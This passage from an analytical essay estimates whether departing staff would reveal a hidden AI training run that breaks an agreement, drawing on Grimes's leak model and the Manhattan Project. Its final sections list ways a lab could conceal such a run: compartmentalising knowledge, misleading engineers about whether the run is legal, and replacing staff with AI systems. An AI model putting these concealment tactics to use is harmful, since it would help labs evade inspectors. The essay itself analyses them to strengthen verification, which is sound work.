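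The assumption that leavers act independently is also doubtful, because people at one lab hear the same arguments and face the same threats. Suppose there is an even chance that the whole staff considers the run justified and nobody reports it, and an even chance that each leaver has a 2% chance of reporting it. The average chance per leaver is still 1%. But with 78 leavers, the chance of a report falls from 54% to 40%, and it can never exceed 50% however many people leave. With 16 leavers it falls by only about one percentage point, so shared beliefs matter most when the estimated chance of a report is high.

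The formula leaves out the people who stay. If each of the remaining 222 staff had just a 0.2% chance of reporting over the eighteen months, the combined chance would rise from 54% to 71%. The omission seems to matter, since some of the people who talked to reporters about Orion were still at OpenAI.

The chance of detection also grows with time. At OpenAI's rate, half of a training staff, or about 150 people in this example, will have left after three and a half years. Even at a p of 1%, the chance that at least one of them has reported the run by then is 78%. This assumes that people who stay silent at first may still speak once their stock has vested and they no longer need a reference. A report three years after the run could still prove a breach, but it would come too late to stop the model from being used.

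### Whether anyone would believe the report

An inspector who receives a report still has to decide whether it is true. If the inspector follows up only a quarter of true reports, p effectively falls from 1% to 0.25%, and the chance of detection with 78 leavers falls from 54% to 18%.

Inspectors would have good reason to be selective. If they oversaw 20 labs that each lost 78 training staff in eighteen months, and only one lab was hiding a run, that lab's leavers would produce 0.78 true reports on average at a p of 1%. If 0.5% of the leavers from the 19 honest labs wrongly reported a breach, perhaps because they saw a restricted project and guessed, there would be about 7.4 false reports. Only about one report in ten would be true.

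That is manageable if the reports contain facts that an inspector can check easily. An inspector can compare a building's address, the number of chips and the month the run began with electricity records and satellite images, and a data-centre technician may be able to supply all three facts. A general claim such as "They are training something they shouldn't" is almost useless. A second witness helps even more. Coxon's warning was hard to dismiss because colleagues still at Anthropic endorsed it, as Fortune (2026) reported. If two former employees independently named the same building, that would be better evidence than one famous researcher's general suspicion.

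### Grimes's model of how long conspiracies last

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate leak rates from real scandals in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). Grimes wanted to show that famous conspiracy theories, such as a faked Moon landing, would need too many people to stay secret. The model assumes that each of N people who know the secret has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in a year. The chance that at least one does so in a year is φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N, the formula used above with everyone in the secret counted instead of only the leavers. After t years, the chance of exposure is

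1 − e^(−tφ).

Grimes estimated p, the chance that any one person exposes the secret in a given year, from three exposed scandals, setting it so that each scandal had an even chance of coming out by the time it did. The estimate was about 4 in a million for both the American surveillance programme revealed by Edward Snowden (30,000 people, six years) and the Tuskegee syphilis study (6,700 people, 25 years). For flawed forensic work at the FBI (500 people, six years), it was about 245 in a million. Using the lowest rate, Grimes calculated that a Moon hoax involving 411,000 people would almost certainly have come out within four years, while 125 people might keep a secret for a century.

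Estimates of the chance of exposure vary too widely to be much help to anyone designing an agreement. For a staff of 300 over eighteen months, Grimes's lowest rate gives a 0.2% chance and the FBI rate gives 10%. If 3,000 people knew of the run, including builders and suppliers, the two rates would give 2% and 54%.

Critics, among them the philosopher M R. X. Dentith, questioned Grimes's choice of examples. All three scandals had become public, and a sample that leaves out secrets still being kept makes leaks look more common than they are. His head counts have the opposite effect, because he included everyone employed by the National Security Agency, though most probably knew nothing about the programme Snowden revealed. If only 3,000 people knew, the true rate was about ten times higher. Readers also found a mathematical error, which the journal corrected. When the group shrank over time,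 the original curves showed the chance of having been exposed falling, which is impossible.

The model also gives odd results for very large groups. Because φ cannot exceed 1, it gives a secret shared by everyone on Earth a 5% chance of lasting three years. Its results are more plausible for a few hundred people, but they depend almost entirely on which scandal was used to estimate the leak rate.

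The three scandals also differ from a hidden training run in who would receive a complaint. Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee study, complained inside the Public Health Service for years before taking the story to a reporter. An agreement with inspectors would give someone like him an office whose job was to act on the complaint, which should raise p above any value Grimes measured.

### The Manhattan Project

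The wartime atomic bomb project is the hardest case for the idea that leavers will give a secret away. About 125,000 people were working on it at its peak in 1944. Workers at the production sites left quickly and had to be replaced, and the historian Alex Wellerstein estimates that the project employed around half a million people in all. Several hundred thousand had therefore left before August 1945, yet the public still did not know what the project was for. If the project had been at its peak size for three years, even Grimes's lowest leak rate would have given a 70% chance of exposure. The secret's survival was therefore unlikely under the model, but it doesn't refute the model.

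If each leaver had had a 1% chance of reporting, thousands would have done so. In a sense many did, since Manhattan Project security investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information, equal to about 0.3% of everyone who worked on the project. In March 1944 a columnist for The Cleveland Press published an article about a forbidden city in New Mexico run by J. Robert Oppenheimer, though it only guessed at the work done there. The talk rarely spread, because editors had agreed to avoid the subject, security officers followed up rumours, and most Americans wanted to win the war. Senator Harry Truman's committee began asking about a huge plant in Washington State in 1943, but Truman stopped when the Secretary of War asked him to.

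To keep the Manhattan Project secret, Leslie Groves, the general in charge, wanted each person to know only what their job required. The young women who operated the uranium-separating machines at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, watched dials and turned knobs without knowing what the machines produced. An operator who left could have described an enormous secret factory but could not have revealed that it was helping to build a bomb.

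That would have been enough for a modern inspector. If an agreement had limited such plants, any of several hundred thousand former workers could have pointed to Oak Ridge on a map. The rule concealed the project's purpose very well, but not a new town of 75,000 people. A data centre with 100,000 chips employs far fewer people than Oak Ridge did, but it still needs construction workers, a very large power supply and a lot of cooling.

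Spies revealed the bomb project to the Soviet Union even though public leaks had not. At least four people at Los Alamos, roughly one in a thousand of the staff, passed information to the Soviet Union. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, described the plutonium bomb in enough detail for Soviet designers to copy it. The spies had access to more information than workers at Oak Ridge because Oppenheimer, believing that the bomb could not be finished otherwise, had persuaded Groves to let scientists at Los Alamos discuss the whole design with each other. The Soviet Union also had clues that did not come from insiders. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

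The Manhattan Project spies passed on secrets while they were still working there, and Soviet intelligence was eager to hear them. Former Oak Ridge workers had neither that knowledge nor anyone eager to listen. An inspectorate can provide the listener, but it would have to be as easy to approach as Soviet intelligence was and much safer to talk to.

### Whether training staff could be kept ignorant

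Dividing knowledge reduces the number of leavers who have anything to report. If only 20 members of a staff of 300 knew that a run broke an agreement, about five of them would leave in eighteen months at OpenAI's rate. At a p of 5%, the chance of a report would then be 23%, compared with 98% if all 78 leavers knew. At a p of 1%, it would be 5%, compared with 54%. A lab could also choose the 20 for their loyalty and pay them to stay, which would make a report even less likely.

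But training a large model is harder to divide into isolated tasks than separating uranium. Engineers need to know how many chips they are using and how large the model is, because the training settings depend on both. When a run goes wrong, the cause may be in the data, the code or the hardware, so people from different teams have to compare notes quickly. OpenAI's restrictions on o1 show that a lab can limit who discusses an algorithm, but everyone on the project still knew it existed. Los Alamos prioritized speed over secrecy when it faced the same conflict.

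A lab would find it easier to mislead its staff about whether a run was legal than to hide the run from them. Managers could say that the government had approved it, or that it was several smaller projects. Most engineers would have no way to check and little reason to doubt it. Governments could make this deception much harder by publishing a register of declared runs with their approximate size and dates. An engineer who couldn't find the run on the register would know something was wrong, even without understanding the rest of the project. Labs would probably resist a public register because it would reveal their plans to competitors. A confidential number that staff could call to check would be a reasonable compromise.

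Labs could also use fewer people. If AI systems took over enough of the engineering to cut the training staff from 300 to 100, the number of leavers in eighteen months would fall from 78 to 26 at OpenAI's rate. With p at 1%, the chance that at least one of them reported the run would fall from 54% to 23%, even if every one of them knew what the lab was doing.
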